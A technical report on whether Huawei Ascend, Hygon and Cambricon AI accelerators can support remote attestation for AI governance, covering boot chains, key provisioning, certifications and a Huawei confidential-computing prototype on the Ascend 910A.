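# Security architecture of Huawei Ascend and other Chinese AI accelerators as a base for attestation

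## What must an AI chip contain before its attestations can be believed?

In remote attestation, a computer or a single chip gives a distant party signed evidence of what it is and what software it has loaded. Websites can already use it to check the security keys their users log in with, and cloud companies offer it to customers who do not want the company's own administrators to see their data. It could also be used in AI governance. States or laboratories that agreed to limit the training of large models would want to check each other's data centres, and they could do part of that checking with chips that report reliably on themselves. A governance feature is a chip function that lets an outside party verify or limit how the chip is used. Any such feature that has to convince someone abroad depends on attestation.

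Suppose an accelerator (a processor built for AI arithmetic) in a Chinese data centre signs a statement about its identity and its firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip. A verifier in another country can check the signature quickly, but whether the verifier should believe the statement depends on things they did not witness: how the key got into the chip, which code ran before the signing, and who else has a copy of the key.

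Three Chinese makers matter most here. Huawei, the telecoms and electronics company in Shenzhen, designs the Ascend accelerators, which it calls NPUs, and the Kunpeng server processors that can host them. The current Ascend generation in late 2026 is the 950 series, which followed the 910C.

Hygon makes server processors derived from designs it licensed from AMD in 2016. It also sells accelerators under the name DCU, including the K100 and the newer BW1000.

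Cambricon, a Beijing company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, specialises in AI chips. Its recent data-centre chips are the Siyuan 590 and 690. It sells no server processors, so its accelerators always depend on another company's host processor.

### From a secret in the chip to a signed report

To produce attestations, each chip needs a random number that no other chip shares. This number is normally kept in eFuses (memory cells that the factory can write only once), out of reach of ordinary software. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), an industry standard, calls it the unique device secret and notes that the manufacturer or the owner may know it, depending on how it was put on the chip. Anyone who knows it can run the rest of the procedure on an ordinary computer and forge the chip's reports while the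 chip does something else.

Trust in a chip's attestations therefore depends heavily on key provisioning, which means placing secrets in chips and issuing certificates for them. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* sets out three factory procedures. In one, a controlled facility generates the secret in advance, injects it and is supposed to keep no copy. In the other two, the chip combines its own randomness with randomness injected from outside, at least 256 bits of each, so the injecting machine never holds the whole secret. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) goes further, describing a prototype built on an accelerator from the British chipmaker Graphcore. Its security chip generates the secret with its own random-number generator on first start-up and then blocks all later firmware from reading it, so even the manufacturer never sees it.

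The chip also needs a root of trust, which consists of the code that runs first, usually fixed in the silicon, and the keys from the factory. Every later check relies on it. Under the Trusted Computing Group's standard, only this code may read the chip secret, and it must block access to the secret before it hands over control. The verifier must trust the designer's claim that the code does this and the chip factory's claim that it made the design it received. The standard also permits a root of trust that the manufacturer can update later, and such updates normally don't change the keys the chip derives. If a chip allows these updates, the verifier must keep trusting the manufacturer for as long as the chip is in use.

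The root of trust then loads firmware. In secure boot, it checks the firmware's digital signature and refuses to run an image without a valid one. In measured boot, it computes a hash of the image, a short fingerprint that changes when any bit of the image changes, and records it for a later report. Kunpeng's *Trusted Computing Framework*, a page of Huawei's processor documentation, makes the same distinction but calls the second kind "trusted boot". A valid signature shows that whoever holds the signing key approved the firmware, but not what the firmware does, and the maker can sign a second, dishonest version at any time. A hash is more specific because it identifies the exact image, but the verifier needs a known hash to compare it with.

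The device key ties the secret and the hash together. A standard recipe is DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine that gives the Trusted Computing Group's document its title. In its simplest form the boot code computes

new secret = H( chip secret ‖ H(firmware) )

where H is a hash function and ‖ means that one string follows the other. (The standard also allows a keyed hash, HMAC, which protects the chip secret better.) The function works in one direction only, so firmware that receives the new secret cannot work back to the chip secret. From the new secret the chip derives a key pair: a private key for signing and a public key with which others check the signature.

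If a toy firmware image consists of the five bytes "hello", its SHA-256 hash begins 2cf24dba. Changing the first byte to make "Hello" produces a hash that begins 185f8db3. The boot code then feeds a different string into the outer hash, obtains a different secret and derives a different key pair. The altered firmware can still report that it is the original, but it cannot sign that report with the original's key, because the boot code blocked access to the chip secret before the firmware started.

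A legitimate security patch also changes the key, so the new key needs a certificate. In Google's profile, the chip issues this certificate itself, signing it with a key derived from the chip secret alone. Each further layer of software then certifies the key of the layer above it. The verifier can therefore recognize a chip that is running unfamiliar firmware and decide whether to trust that firmware.

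This leaves the first key, for which the maker issues a certificate. A verifier that accepts the maker's root certificate accepts every chip certified under it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference description by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues for the Internet Engineering Task Force, says that the verifier trusts the manufacturer and expresses that trust by storing the manufacturer's key. It also says that a verifier can limit its trust to individual devices by storing their keys instead, after a security analysis of each device or a check with whoever vouches for it. But if someone has corrupted the provisioning process, the verifier can't tell forged evidence from genuine evidence.

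To request a report, the verifier sends the chip a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once. The chip puts the nonce into its report with the recorded hashes and signs the report. A matching nonce proves that the chip signed the report after the verifier's request, so the report is not a replay of an earlier one. The hashes themselves may still be weeks old, since the chip may have recorded them at start-up.

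Last, the verifier compares the hashes with a list of known-good values, which usually also comes from the maker. A match shows only that the chip loaded the maker's official firmware, unless the verifier can read the source code and rebuild the identical image from it.

### Why one security feature is no evidence of another

Product literature tends to treat these features as one, but a chip can have some without the others. A chip with only secure boot refuses unsigned firmware but cannot prove this to a remote party. A server with a TPM, the international standard security chip, can start whatever is on the disk and report what it started. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the TPM does not collect the values to be reported and depends on another component to supply them.

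A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is an area of a processor whose code and data the rest of the machine, including its administrator, cannot read or change. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) lists attestability as an optional property of a TEE, but reserves the name "confidential computing" for work done in a hardware TEE that attests.

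The distinction matters for chips built on Arm designs. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, leaves Arm's older TrustZone technology out of its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) because TrustZone does not provide remote attestation of the code inside it. A data sheet that lists TrustZone is therefore not evidence that the chip can attest, though a maker can add attestation by other means.

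A chip might also sign a truthful report on its firmware but leave its working memory open to the administrator, who could change the workload after the report is signed. Confidential virtual machines, which shield a whole virtual machine from the host software that runs it, only partly prevent this. ANSSI explains that the host can add memory pages after the machine has started, and the report does not cover them. The usual remedy is for the code in the first, measured pages to verify everything it loads afterwards.

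### A working case: Nvidia GPUs on Alibaba Cloud

Accelerator attestation is already a commercial product in China, though on American chips. Alibaba Cloud's *Build a heterogeneous confidential computing environment*, a customer guide updated in March 2026, describes rented machines in a Beijing zone that pair an Nvidia GPU with an Intel processor. The processor's TDX feature creates the confidential virtual machine, and the GPU joins it over an encrypted channel set up with SPDM, a protocol that lets a host authenticate a device. The firmware versions in the guide begin with 96.00, as on the H100 that outside researchers have examined, so the GPU is probably also from the Hopper generation.

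*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how Nvidia's H100 performs attestation. Several small security processors start in sequence, and their firmware signatures are checked. On some boards, a separate chip from Microchip starts first and adds a second check on the earliest firmware. Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each GPU's fuses at manufacture. At start-up, the GPU derives an attestation key from a fused secret and firmware measurements, much as in DICE, and the identity key signs a certificate for it. The certificate chain has five certificates and ends at Nvidia's own root. The attestation report contains 64 measurement records.

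Alibaba's guide includes the log of a successful check, which follows the order set out above. The verification program generates a nonce, validates the GPU's certificate chain, checks whether Nvidia has revoked any certificate, and verifies the nonce and signature on the report. It then fetches two signed lists of reference values, one for the driver and one for the GPU's built-in firmware, and compares them with the measurements. On the largest machines, the same process covers eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them.

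Two details of the log would matter to a verifier abroad. First, the program runs inside the rented machine and generates the nonce there, so the tenant can trust its output, but a third party would have to send its own nonce and receive the raw report, or verify the virtual machine first. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), which covers Nvidia's next generation, the remote party checks both a signed statement from the Intel processor and the GPU's report. Second, the customer installs the verification software from an Alibaba server, and the revocation check goes through an Alibaba service with the check's nonce switched off. In principle, the operator of that service could replay an old answer from before a revocation. Nothing suggests that Alibaba does this, and a cautious verifier could get its tools elsewhere.

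According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 leaves its high-bandwidth memory and the NVLink connections between GPUs unencrypted; the later B100 encrypts both. Nvidia's scheme also needs a host processor with a TEE, so the host matters as much as the accelerator. This dependence is a design choice, since the Graphcore prototype needed no trusted host in one of its modes. The prototype's security extensions took up less than 1% of the chip and slowed training by under 5%. Chip area is thus unlikely to be what stops an accelerator maker, although the prototype left some links between chips unencrypted and was not presented as a finished product.

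Nvidia's documentation is also incomplete. Gu and colleagues had to piece the design together from patents, open driver code and intercepted messages. They found that an Nvidia talk and the company's patents name different security processors as the one responsible for attestation. When they scanned the H100's main register window in its confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 fields still returned values, and no public document explains them all. Thin documentation of Chinese chips has to be judged against this standard, which is not very high.

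### When the owner and the maker are the adversary

Commercial confidential computing protects a customer from the operator of a rented machine. The Confidential Computing Consortium says the aim is to make an attack by the operator no longer worth its cost, but adds that nation states may weigh that cost differently. ANSSI sorts the possible attackers into four kinds. The last column of the table applies its list to a foreign check on a Chinese data centre, which is an inference because ANSSI was writing for cloud users.

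| Attacker | Commercial confidential computing | Foreign check on a Chinese data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Another customer on the same machine | Covered | Of little interest |
| The machine's administrator | Covered; the main purpose | Works for the party under inspection |
| Someone with physical access | Invasive attacks excluded | The owner, who may have the boards for years |
| The manufacturer, its suppliers, or a power able to coerce them | Excluded | The maker, and possibly its government |

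The commercial protections are weakest against the attacks that a foreign verifier most needs them to stop. Even in the second row, ANSSI judges the technology not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. The Consortium says a TEE should resist simple physical attacks, such as tapping a memory bus, but ANSSI reports that hardware vendors exclude physical attacks from their security targets. Nobody's threat model covers an owner who opens the chip package in a laboratory.

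The fourth row is the most serious. Without breaking into anything, a maker that controls the root certificate can generate a key pair on a laptop, certify it as belonging to a genuine accelerator, and sign any report it wants. The forged report would pass every check of the kind in Alibaba's log. Generating the secret inside the chip does not prevent this, because the forger never uses a chip. Vaswani and colleagues assumed that attackers control manufacturing and assembly once the design is complete, but they still had to trust the chip's designers and the service that issues its certificates.

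This is also why Nvidia's GPUs in Beijing are an imperfect model for Ascend. An American verifier of the Beijing machines would rely on an American maker to report on a Chinese owner, and the maker has no obvious reason to lie on the owner's behalf. The maker and owner of an Ascend chip in a Chinese data centre answer to the same government, and where Huawei runs the cloud they are the same company. A Chinese verifier of Nvidia chips in Texas would have the same problem, because the maker and owner would both answer to the US government.

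Two further gaps matter little to a commercial customer but more to a foreign verifier. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that an attestation contains no information about who operates the machine, so a user cannot judge the risk of physical attack. A foreign verifier would want to know both the operator and the location. The second gap is that an owner can decline to produce a report. A customer can respond by not sending any data to the machine and loses little, but a verifier cannot tell whether the chip is broken or has been hidden.

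## What root of trust and boot chain do Huawei's chips have?

Huawei claims a hardware root of trust, secure boot and DICE for Ascend, but most of what it has published about how they work concerns Kunpeng. The claim for Ascend appears in one paragraph of a white paper on computing security that Huawei (2025) released in September. Huawei writes that both the NPU and the baseboard management controller (BMC) have a hardware root of trust, support secure boot and DICE, and resist physical tampering and malicious code. The BMC is a small separate computer on the server board that switches the machine on and monitors it. Ascend servers also work with standard TPMs.

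The same paragraph covers software that loads later. Ascend can repeatedly measure key files, access-control policies and the running state of the NPU, and report the results through remote attestation. Huawei also states, in its description of the NPU TEE (an isolated environment for models and data), that the root of trust supports a report containing the NPU's identity and security status.

A chip with all of these features would have most of what attestation needs. But the white paper's paragraph does not name an Ascend model, so a buyer cannot tell whether it covers 910Cs already installed or only later chips. It mentions DICE without explaining which firmware is hashed. A notice at the front of the white paper also states that a customer's purchase may not include some of the features described.

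### The Kunpeng boot, step by step

Huawei gives much more detail for its server processors. *Secure Boot*, in Huawei's Kunpeng documentation, describes two chains of checks in one server. The first begins in the BMC, which gets power before the main processor. The BMC's boot ROM (memory that can't be changed after manufacture) uses a value in eFuse to check the firmware of a security core. The checks then continue to the BIOS, the firmware that prepares the main processor and starts the operating system. According to Huawei's *Kunpeng Trusted Computing Architecture*, the BMC's trusted core can also hold a TPCM, a Chinese security module that controls the boot.

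The second chain begins in the Kunpeng processor itself:

1. The processor runs BSBC (Boot-rom Secure Boot Code), which is fixed in its boot ROM.
2. BSBC reads Huawei's root public key from the header of the next program, BaseBIOS. It hashes the key and compares the result with a hash in eFuse.
3. If the two match, BSBC verifies the signature on a second-level certificate. If that succeeds too, BaseBIOS can run.
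4. BaseBIOS uses the second-level certificate to check the signatures on the UEFI firmware, which is the main part of the BIOS, and on other boot firmware.
5. UEFI can check the operating system's loader and the option ROMs, which are small pieces of firmware on plug-in cards.

The root public key is not secret, so it can sit in ordinary flash memory. If someone swaps it for their own key, the hash changes and step 2 fails. Storing only the hash also saves fuses, because a SHA-256 hash fills 32 bytes of them, while a 4,096-bit RSA key would fill 512. Huawei does not say why it uses a second-level certificate, but makers usually use one so they can keep the root private key locked away and sign everyday releases with a lesser key.

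Steps 2 to 4 are mandatory. Step 5 is off by default because Huawei wants the server to work with many operating systems. Customers who turn it on can load Microsoft's certificates or their own. A Kunpeng server as delivered therefore requires Huawei's firmware but will start almost any operating system. A foreign verifier could learn very little from secure boot alone about the software that trains a model.

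Measured boot fills part of that gap. In Huawei's *Trusted Boot*, the processor's root of trust checks the BIOS signature and also hashes the BIOS, and the BIOS then hashes the boot loader. A TPM on the board keeps the results in registers that software cannot set directly. Software can only "extend" a register, and the TPM then computes

new value = H( old value ‖ hash of the next component )

The same final value therefore requires the same components in the same order. Huawei's *Remote Attestation* explains that register 0 normally covers the BIOS and register 7 covers the state of secure boot. A verifier who receives a signed copy of register 7 can learn whether the owner switched on the check in step 5.

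According to Huawei's *Hardware RoT*, Kunpeng's fuses hold a "root key" as well as the data for the root public key. Huawei does not explain what the root key is for. It is probably the chip secret from which Kunpeng derives its device keys, because Huawei mentions DICE in the same sentence as the key, and DICE requires a secret of this kind.

### How much of this carries over to Ascend

For Ascend, Huawei has documented the security features and named some of the components, but readers have to infer the boot steps. In the white paper's paragraph on Ascend, Huawei writes that BSBC, BaseBIOS, the firmware of a hardware security module (HSM) and the BMC software have passed Common Criteria evaluation. The wording is nearly the same as in *Hardware RoT*, which describes Kunpeng. There is also some evidence that Huawei uses one boot design in many chips. In *Certification Report Huawei BSBC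 2.0*, which covers the Dutch evaluation of the boot code, Kvassnes (2022) notes that BSBC is meant to run on "the Huawei HSM product range". Huawei also has little reason to design another security block for its most important accelerators when it already has a tested one.

The inference has weak points, though. The white paper's paragraph covers NPUs and BMC chips together, so Huawei's sentence would still be true if only the BMC on an Ascend server ran BSBC. The shared wording may only mean that somebody reused a paragraph. The Ascend version also lacks the Kunpeng version's statements that the root keys are in eFuse and that the processor has a built-in HSM.

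| Part of the chain | Kunpeng | Ascend |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware root of trust | Documented | Documented |
| Secure boot | Documented step by step | Documented as a feature |
| BSBC and BaseBIOS | Documented | Named, but possibly for the BMC only |
| Root key hash in eFuse | Documented | Inferred |
| Second-level certificate | Documented | Inferred |
| UEFI stage | Documented | Unknown |
| DICE | Named | Named |

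Huawei's instructions for the Ascend 310B, a small chip for edge devices such as the Atlas 200I DK A2 developer kit, use a different name, Hboot2. Huawei's *编译Hboot2* ("Compiling Hboot2") explains how customers can build this boot component from source code. Huawei's *efuse-tool工具介绍* (an introduction to the tool) describes a program that burns a fuse field, also called hboot2. It warns that the burn is irreversible but does not explain what the field does. The burn command takes no key or hash as input, so the burn more likely changes a setting than installs a customer's own key.

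These instructions show that at least one Ascend chip has eFuses, that the customer can burn one field of them, and that the customer can compile one boot stage. It is unknown whether BSBC runs before Hboot2 on that chip, and the data-centre chips may boot quite differently. Recent Ascend NPUs most likely contain some version of BSBC and the HSM, but public documents do not show which version, or whether it follows the Kunpeng steps exactly.

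### What the HSM 2.0 can do

If Ascend does contain Huawei's HSM, the best public description of it is Huawei's (2023) Common Criteria security target for its HSM 2.0 management firmware. A security target lists the maker's security claims about a product, which a laboratory then tests. The HSM is a separate block inside a larger chip, with its own working memory, boot ROM, cryptographic circuits, eFuses and true random number generator. The main processor sends it requests through a dedicated mailbox.

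The HSM also has its own small processor, with a feature called physical memory protection that limits which addresses each piece of code can access. Huawei's glossary describes physical memory protection as a feature of RISC-V processors, so the HSM almost certainly uses RISC-V, an open instruction set that Huawei can use without a licence from Arm.

BSBC and BaseBIOS belong to the same block. According to the security target for BaseBIOS (Huawei, 2022), BaseBIOS is stored encrypted in external flash. The first-stage code in the HSM's ROM decrypts it, authenticates it and loads it into the HSM's memory. BaseBIOS then checks and loads the management firmware, which offers services to the rest of the chip at runtime, including several relevant to attestation.

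The HSM can export an authenticated identity for a chip, a board or a whole device, and it can combine the identities of parts into the identity of the board or device that contains them. A verifier with a record of the original pairing could use this to detect that someone had moved a chip to another board.

Remote attestation works much as it does with a TPM. The HSM keeps measurements in registers and signs them, software on the main processor sends the signed report, and a remote server checks it. According to Huawei, the report can cover measurements made both at start-up and later.

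The later measurements come from a service that Huawei calls dynamic integrity measurement. A hashing circuit reads the chip's external memory directly, and the HSM compares the hash with a reference value, periodically and on request. It raises an alarm if the two differ. For governance, this would improve on boot measurements alone, at least for code that should stay unchanged in memory.

However, the service depends on software outside the HSM. Huawei assumes that the main processor's BIOS, the operating system in its TEE and the HSM's driver are trustworthy. Once after each start, a caller that has not identified itself can choose what the HSM will measure. An owner who controlled the software that made this first call could have the HSM measure harmless memory.

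The security target allows a caller in the ordinary user role to reset the registers as well as extend them. A standard TPM clears its boot registers only when the machine restarts. If Huawei's rule covers the boot registers, software with that role could erase a true record and build a false one, which the HSM would sign. Huawei may restrict this in the HSM's guidance documents, which it delivers to customers in encrypted form.

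### What the certificates cover

Common Criteria certificates give an Evaluation Assurance Level from EAL1 to EAL7, which measures how deeply the laboratory examined the product. A plus sign after the level marks extra requirements. For the four Huawei products below, these are stronger evidence of security at the development sites and the most demanding grade of vulnerability analysis. SGS Brightsight (formerly Brightsight), a laboratory in Delft, evaluated all four under the Dutch national scheme, NSCIB. TÜV Rheinland Nederland certified the first three, and TrustCB's *Certificate* covers the fourth.

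| Firmware | Level | Date | Certification body |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSBC V1.5 | EAL4+ | 30 October 2020 | TÜV Rheinland Nederland |
| BSBC 2.0 | EAL5+ | 25 February 2022 | TÜV Rheinland Nederland |
| BaseBIOS 2.0 | EAL5+ | 24 January 2023 | TÜV Rheinland Nederland |
| HSM 2.0 management firmware | EAL4+ | 18 November 2023 | TrustCB |

These certificates have some value because a European laboratory has examined the code that runs first, which a foreign verifier could not otherwise have assumed. Kvassnes reports that the evaluators of BSBC 2.0 reviewed the implementation thoroughly, repeated some of Huawei's own tests and found no weakness they could exploit.

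The laboratory spent only one week on attack testing, all of it on logical attacks. It did not try to disturb the chip with voltage or clock faults, or to read secrets from its power use, because Huawei does not claim that the boot code resists such attacks. *Certification Report Huawei BaseBIOS 2.0* (Kvassnes, 2023) and *Certification Report Huawei BSBC V1.5* (Kvassnes, 2020), which covers the older BSBC, each also report one week of logical tests. In the 2023 report, Kvassnes warns that some key sizes in the BaseBIOS security target are too weak against a highly capable attacker.

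All four certificates in the table are for software. In its security target for the HSM firmware, Huawei excludes the HSM hardware from the evaluated product and relies on it to resist probing, induced faults and leakage. Huawei assumes that the hardware has its own EAL4+ certificate. That certificate may well exist, but it is not among the four in the table.

The target also assumes that the chip sits in network equipment such as firewalls and routers, in a secure place where "no unauthorized person has physical access". Huawei added this assumption in January 2023, during the evaluation. An AI data centre may be just as well guarded, but its guards work for the owner, who could still get physical access to the chip. Huawei builds physical protection into its Kunpeng servers. Its *Hardware Security* lists debugging ports that can be disabled and chip packages that are hard to remove, and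 says the boards passed Huawei's own verification. The Dutch certificates for the boot and HSM firmware do not cover any of this.

None of the four names an Ascend chip. The test chip for BSBC 2.0 was a multi-core communications processor running at up to 2 GHz. TrustCB states that its certificate applies only to the product version and configuration that the laboratory evaluated. If an Ascend NPU runs the same firmware on different hardware, the certificate is encouraging but does not cover it. Huawei has also had AI software certified in the same scheme. TÜV Rheinland's *Certificate* for MindSpore 1.2, Huawei's framework for building models, is at EAL2+, but it has no bearing on the chip. One of Huawei's other product certificates could still name Ascend.

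Even an EAL5+ certificate for Ascend would not oblige foreign governments to accept the full result. Governments accept each other's certificates only up to EAL2 under the international recognition agreement, and generally up to EAL4 under the European one. A government outside the Netherlands would have to decide for itself how much weight to give the assurance above those levels.

On 26 May 2026, two state-backed Chinese centres published their first security assessment results to include AI chips. They approved nine chips from seven makers, including the Ascend 310 and 910 (Li, *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List*, 2026). *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* (DIGITIMES, 2026) gives the grade as Level I and links the list to China's policy on buying domestic technology. The centres assess the developer as well as the product, on criteria that include core technologies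 and security safeguards (MLex, *Huawei, Alibaba AI chips clear China security assessment*, 2026). The approval may matter a great deal to a Chinese ministry choosing a supplier, but a foreign verifier would be relying on the judgement of the other side's government, and the approval does not replace a test report on the boot chain.

### Who puts in the keys

Huawei has published very little about key provisioning. On Kunpeng, the root public key belongs to Huawei. Huawei writes that the root keys go into the processor through eFuse, but does not say who operates the equipment that burns them or whether anybody keeps a copy.

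According to the HSM target, the fuses must contain a hardware key that only the HSM can read. After the firmware is loaded into the HSM, somebody installs the HSM on a circuit board and sets "platform specific keys and certificates". Huawei doesn't say who does this, so it might be Huawei or a contractor that assembles boards. The target also assumes that procedures after delivery prevent anyone from copying or stealing the firmware or its manufacturing data. The laboratory accepted this assumption.

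It is unknown whether the chip generates its own secret or receives it from a machine in the factory. In either case, Huawei could certify a false key if it controls the root certificate.

Huawei's *Remote Attestation* describes a verifier that checks the signed report with a "hardware public key certificate" and compares the hashes with baseline values. It does not name the issuer of the certificate or the source of the baselines. As the maker of the processor, Huawei probably controls both, but this is an inference, and it requires more assumptions for Ascend.

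A verifier abroad would want to download an Ascend chip's certificate chain, a list of revoked certificates, and reference hashes for each official firmware version. Alibaba's customers can already get the equivalents for Nvidia GPUs. It is unclear whether Huawei offers any of these to the public for Ascend. It may offer them only to customers, or give out reference hashes on request.

Reference hashes would also be of limited use because Huawei ships BaseBIOS and the HSM firmware encrypted, so outsiders cannot read what the official images do. Huawei security specialist 李 (2025) acknowledges a wider problem of this kind in *Trusted Security Applications Based on openUBMC*, which lists secure signing and the cross-auditing of code among the major gaps in China's security ecosystem and cites an American-led industry programme for reviewing firmware as a useful example.

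Some companies build servers around Kunpeng boards and write their own BMC software. Huawei's *Secure Boot Application for Partners' BMC* describes a partner mode for these servers, in which the existing chain signs a digest of the partner's root certificate and the BMC then accepts firmware that the partner has signed. A verifier of such a server has to trust the partner's signing keys as well as Huawei's. Ascend servers also have BMC chips, so the same arrangement could apply to them, though Huawei documents it for Kunpeng.

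### Protection against old firmware

Secure boot by itself accepts every version the maker has signed, including those with known security flaws. An owner who wanted to defeat a governance feature could install an old release with a suitable flaw. The defence is a fuse-based counter that can only go up.

Huawei documents this defence for both BaseBIOS and the HSM firmware. Each image has a version number, and the code that loads or installs the image compares this number with the counter. If the number is too low, the code rejects the image and tries a recovery copy. If that copy also fails, the HSM resets when the image is its own firmware, and BaseBIOS stays in what Huawei calls a secure state. Huawei also lists a revoked signing key as a reason to refuse an HSM firmware upgrade.

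Huawei Cloud's *Before You Start* tells customers who rent its Ascend bare-metal servers that they can reinstall NPU firmware only at the current version or a later one. This restriction could come from a fuse counter in the NPU or from a simple check in the installation program. An owner with full control of the machine could bypass the check by replacing the installation program, but could not turn back the fuse counter.

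Even a fuse counter only constrains the owner, because Huawei signs the images and assigns their version numbers.

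## Can an Ascend chip isolate a workload and prove what it ran?

A chip that starts with genuine firmware can then run any workload, from answering customers' questions to training a large model. To learn what it ran, a verifier needs the chip to check what the job consists of and prevent the machine's owner from tampering with it. Huawei researchers have made an Ascend 910A do much of this in a laboratory. Huawei has since announced products with similar features, but has published far less about how they work.

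Dhar, Thorens and colleagues built the prototype at Huawei's research centre in Zurich and first described it in *ASCEND-CC* (2024). *GUARDAIN* (2025), by the same group, described a fuller version that extended the design to training. The design is meant for commercial settings in which one company owns a secret model, another owns sensitive data, and a cloud provider runs the machine. None of them trusts the others, and the cloud provider controls everything except the NPU. The NPU is the only hardware that the model and data owners have to trust, whereas Nvidia's scheme needs a trusted host processor.

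The prototype uses these parts of the 910A:

- The control CPU runs the NPU's firmware and manages its connection to the host.
- Thirty-two AI cores do the neural-network arithmetic.
- Four AI CPUs, which are general-purpose Arm cores, handle other work and have built-in instructions for encryption.
- The task scheduler hands each piece of work to an AI core or an AI CPU.
- The system memory management unit (SMMU) holds the table of NPU memory addresses that the host can reach.
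- The HSM keeps the chip's root key in eFuse.

Dhar and colleagues say that the manufacturer programs the root key. This supports the inference that Ascend data-centre chips contain an HSM, though the researchers do not say which version.

Normally the host controls the chip. Its driver copies the model and data into the NPU's memory and writes a queue of tasks there. Each task points to an operator, a small program for one step such as a matrix multiplication, and to the operator's inputs. The host can read or change any of this at any time.

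### One protected inference run

The prototype changes the sequence as follows:

1. The model owner and the data owner each agree on a secret key with the NPU through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method that works even if others can read the messages. The NPU also sends its signed firmware version. The HSM stores both keys.
2. The host copies the encrypted model and encrypted data into NPU memory and tells the NPU to run the model.
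3. The control CPU removes the host's entries from the SMMU. The host can no longer read or write the model, the data or the task queue.
4. The task scheduler checks the order of the tasks, and an AI CPU checks the operators' code.
5. The AI CPUs decrypt the model and the data where they lie in memory.
6. The AI cores and AI CPUs run the model.
7. An AI CPU encrypts the result with the data owner's key.
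8. The NPU gives the host access to the encrypted result, and the host copies it out.
9. The NPU overwrites the input with zeros before it returns that memory to the host. The decrypted model stays locked in place for the next query, and the NPU erases it when the session ends.

The order of these steps protects the model. A host that could delay step 3 until after step 5 could read everything, so the scheduler starts decryption only when the control CPU confirms that the host has lost access. If the host interrupts the removal of its access, no confirmation arrives and the run stops.

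Because the host chooses where results go, it could steal the model's weights by placing the output area on top of them and then collecting them as if they were the answer. To prevent this, the NPU's memory manager rejects any request for memory already in use. The control CPU also blocks debugging commands, which would otherwise let the host inspect NPU memory.

### Task attestation with three operators

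The host writes the task queue before it loses access to the memory, so it could have added a task that copies weights into the result. Locking the memory does not remove such a task, but task attestation detects it.

Dhar and colleagues explain the check with a job of three operators. B1 copies two matrices into the NPU, B2 multiplies them, and B3 copies the product out. The check relies on message authentication codes (MACs), which are short tags that only someone with the secret key can compute and that change if the message changes. The model owner shares key K_M with the NPU, and the data owner shares key K_D with it.

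The model owner computes a tag for each operator and then one tag for the whole sequence:

b1 = MAC(K_M, B1), and likewise b2 and b3

S = MAC(K_M, b1 ‖ b2 ‖ b3)

The host loads the three operators at addresses 0x10, 0x20 and 0x30 and sends this list to the data owner. The data owner, who has received S from the model owner, returns two more tags:

P1 = MAC(K_D, list of addresses)

P2 = MAC(K_D, S)

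When the run begins, the scheduler reads the addresses in the locked queue, computes their tag and compares it with P1. An AI CPU then decrypts the operator at each address and checks its tag. Finally, it rebuilds S from the three tags and compares the result with P2. It decrypts the model's weights only if everything matches.

If the host swaps the last two tasks, the queue becomes 0x10, 0x30, 0x20 and the first comparison fails. If it puts different code at 0x20, the tag for B2 fails. The host might also add a fourth task and send the data owner all four addresses. P1 would then match, but the rebuilt sequence would have four tags, so the comparison with P2 would fail.

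The tags cover the operators and their order, but not the addresses from which each operator reads its inputs. For those addresses, the design depends on the memory manager's rule against overlaps.

In task attestation, the NPU itself does the checking and stops if something is wrong. It produces no signed report, so the data owner learns that the check succeeded only by receiving a result encrypted with K_D. A third party would learn nothing, which limits what task attestation can do for a foreign verifier.

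### What the protection costs

The prototype adds very little to the running time, except when a small model handles a short input.

| Workload on one Ascend 910A | Added time |
|---|---|
| Inference, GPT-Neo (125 million parameters), 50 tokens of input | 16.03% |
| Inference, GPT-Neo, 2,000 tokens | 0.91% |
| Inference, Llama3-ChatQA (8 billion parameters), about 2,000 tokens | 0.028% |
| Training, nanoGPT (162 million parameters), batches of 4 | 0.16% |
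| Training, ResNet-152 (an image model), batches of 256 | 0.0003% |

The share shrinks with longer inputs because the encryption work grows in proportion to the input, while the model's own work grows faster. It also shrinks with larger models, which take longer to run but need a similar amount of encryption. Across all the Llama models that Dhar and colleagues tested, with up to 13 billion parameters, protection generally added less than 0.1% to the run time. It did not change the answers.

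These figures leave out loading, when the NPU has to lock, check and decrypt the whole model. For GPT-Neo this adds about 0.17 seconds, or 50–71% of the normal loading time. For a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, removing and restoring the host's access takes about 7 seconds if the SMMU handles memory in 4-kilobyte pages. With one-gigabyte pages, it takes only about 15 microseconds per page. Either delay would matter little to a cloud service, which loads a model once and then answers many queries.

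Other ways of protecting NPUs have slowed them down more. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2024), who designed an isolation scheme for NPUs built into a larger chip, put the slowdown from commercial protection at 10–20%, but that figure comes from different hardware and cannot be compared directly with GuardAIn's. GuardAIn slows the NPU so little in large part because it serves only one customer at a time, so the NPU does not have to separate several customers' memory.

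For training, the NPU has to check three sequences of operators instead of one. The forward pass runs the model and measures its error, the backward pass works out how each weight should change, and the update pass changes the weights. The model owner compiles all three in advance into a single fixed program, which the NPU checks as it would for inference. Protection did not change the training loss in the experiment. The evidence for training comes from small models because training a large language model would have cost too much.

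### What the prototype takes for granted

Dhar and colleagues exclude denial of service and side channels, which are clues such as timing or power use that can help an attacker work out secrets. These exclusions are common for a cloud customer, but the owner of an inspected data centre could measure the chip's power use for months.

They argue that physical access does not help an attacker, because the NPU encrypts everything that enters or leaves. But the model is decrypted in the NPU's high-bandwidth memory while it runs, and an owner with a good laboratory might open the package and tap that memory. Nvidia's H100 also leaves its high-bandwidth memory unencrypted.

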